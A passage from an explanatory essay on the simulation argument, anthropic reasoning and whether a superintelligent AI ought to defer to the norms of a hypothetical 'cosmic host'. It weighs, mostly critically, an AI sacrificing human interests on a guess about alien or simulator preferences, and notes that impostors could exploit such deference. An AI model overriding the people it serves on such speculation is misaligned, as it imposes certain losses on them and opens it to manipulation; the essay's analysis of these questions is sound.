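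*A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects a mistake in this reasoning. *H* cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many people beforehand as those that don't. Suppose one civilisation has 10¹¹ people and then runs 1,000 simulations of its history, while another has 10¹⁷ people and never runs any. The formula gives 99.8%, but only about 0.1% of these people are simulated. One repair is to assume that such extreme differences don't occur. The other is to count only people who, like us, are among the first 10¹¹ in their civilisation or simulation, which returns the fraction in the example to 99.8%.

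Under SSA, the chance that we are simulated also depends on how many civilisations exist. Suppose that only one civilisation ever arises naturally, and that it has a 1% chance of running a million simulations of itself. Under SSA, the chance that we are simulated is then about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no simulations exist. If there are very many such civilisations, about 1% of them run simulations, and the chance rises to 99.99%. Under SIA, it is 99.99% in both cases. Bostrom makes a similar point with a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises. Without SIA, the chance that we are simulated is about 50% if only one outcome happens, but much higher if both happen in different branches.

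Even someone convinced by all this might not need to change much. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of a civilisation for each original, and that simulations end before anyone settles other galaxies. One policy produces 1 unit of value wherever a civilisation adopts it. Another produces a million units by improving the distant future, but only in the original. With a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original, the second policy is worth about 999 units in expectation, so it is still about a thousand times better than the first, instead of a million times. With more than a million copies per original, the first policy would be better. A simulated civilisation might also have reason to please its simulators, if it could tell what would please them.

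Turning the formula's fraction into a credence takes a further step. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that anyone with specific information about whether they are simulated should rely on that information, not on the overall proportion. Bostrom's principle applies only to people who have no such information, so the dispute is about whether ordinary experience provides any. The argument also assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, which Bostrom says follows from a widely accepted position in the philosophy of mind.

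A different worry is that simulated people can't trust their beliefs about computers, including the ones that suggested they were simulated. This is less damaging than it was for Boltzmann brains, because if simulation is what makes our evidence misleading, Bostrom's third claim is true anyway. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom stresses that the argument rests on empirical premises about future technology, unlike the traditional sceptical worry that a demon might be deceiving us. Those premises could turn out to be false.

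### The case against deferring to the host

Advanced civilisations may not want to influence anyone else. They might stop expanding once coordination becomes too difficult, hide for fear of attack, or leave young civilisations alone because they value diversity. One answer is that the host includes only civilisations that seek influence. But the host might then be a small minority of advanced civilisations, which would give its preferences less moral authority.

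Trade by prediction works only between agents who can anticipate each other's reasoning, and very different minds may not reason alike. Octopuses solve problems well without any human-style theory of rational choice, and intelligent aliens might be as different from us as octopuses are.

A large world creates a problem for the prudential argument. If every possible kind of civilisation exists somewhere, some would reward us for an act and others would punish us for it. We would need to know which group is more common or controls more resources, and in an infinite universe that depends on a measure. If we have no idea which group outweighs the other, we have no prudential reason for or against the act.

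Deference could also sacrifice human interests for nothing, since an AI that gave up something people need would cause a certain loss based only on a guess about what the host would prefer. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) describes a related danger, that someone could exploit an AI's deference by posing as the authority it defers to. The post also distinguishes deferring to powerful aliens, which might be a matter of self-interest, from deferring to simulators, which would raise questions closer to theology, so a single rule of deference is unlikely to suit both.

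Setting aside a reserve, as Bostrom recommends, is much easier to defend than obeying a guess about what the norms are. If an AI set aside 1% of the resources within reach for whatever norms it might later discover, people would lose at most that 1%, and probably a smaller share of what they value, since their wants are fairly easy to satisfy. But even a superintelligence might never discover any norms. It might work out by reasoning alone which rules would suit many kinds of agent, but not which agents exist or what they have actually agreed.

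### What each conclusion depends on

| Conclusion | Does it need a large world? | Does it need a particular decision theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful civilisations exist beyond our reach | Yes | No |
| We have moral reasons to respect a host's norms | Only if the host consists of distant civilisations | No, but it needs a contested view of morality or of what we owe others |
| We should trade with agents we can never contact | Yes, unless the partner is a simulator | Yes, unless we might be the partner's simulation of us |
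| We are probably simulated | Under SSA, yes, if each civilisation is unlikely to run simulations; under SIA, no | No |
| AIs that can meet may lock in incompatible demands | No | No |
| A superintelligence should be cooperative and have goals that are easy to satisfy | No | No |

The last conclusion doesn't depend on there being a cosmic host. People on Earth would have to live with the AI long before any distant civilisation did, and they too would be safer if it cooperated readily and didn't always want more.
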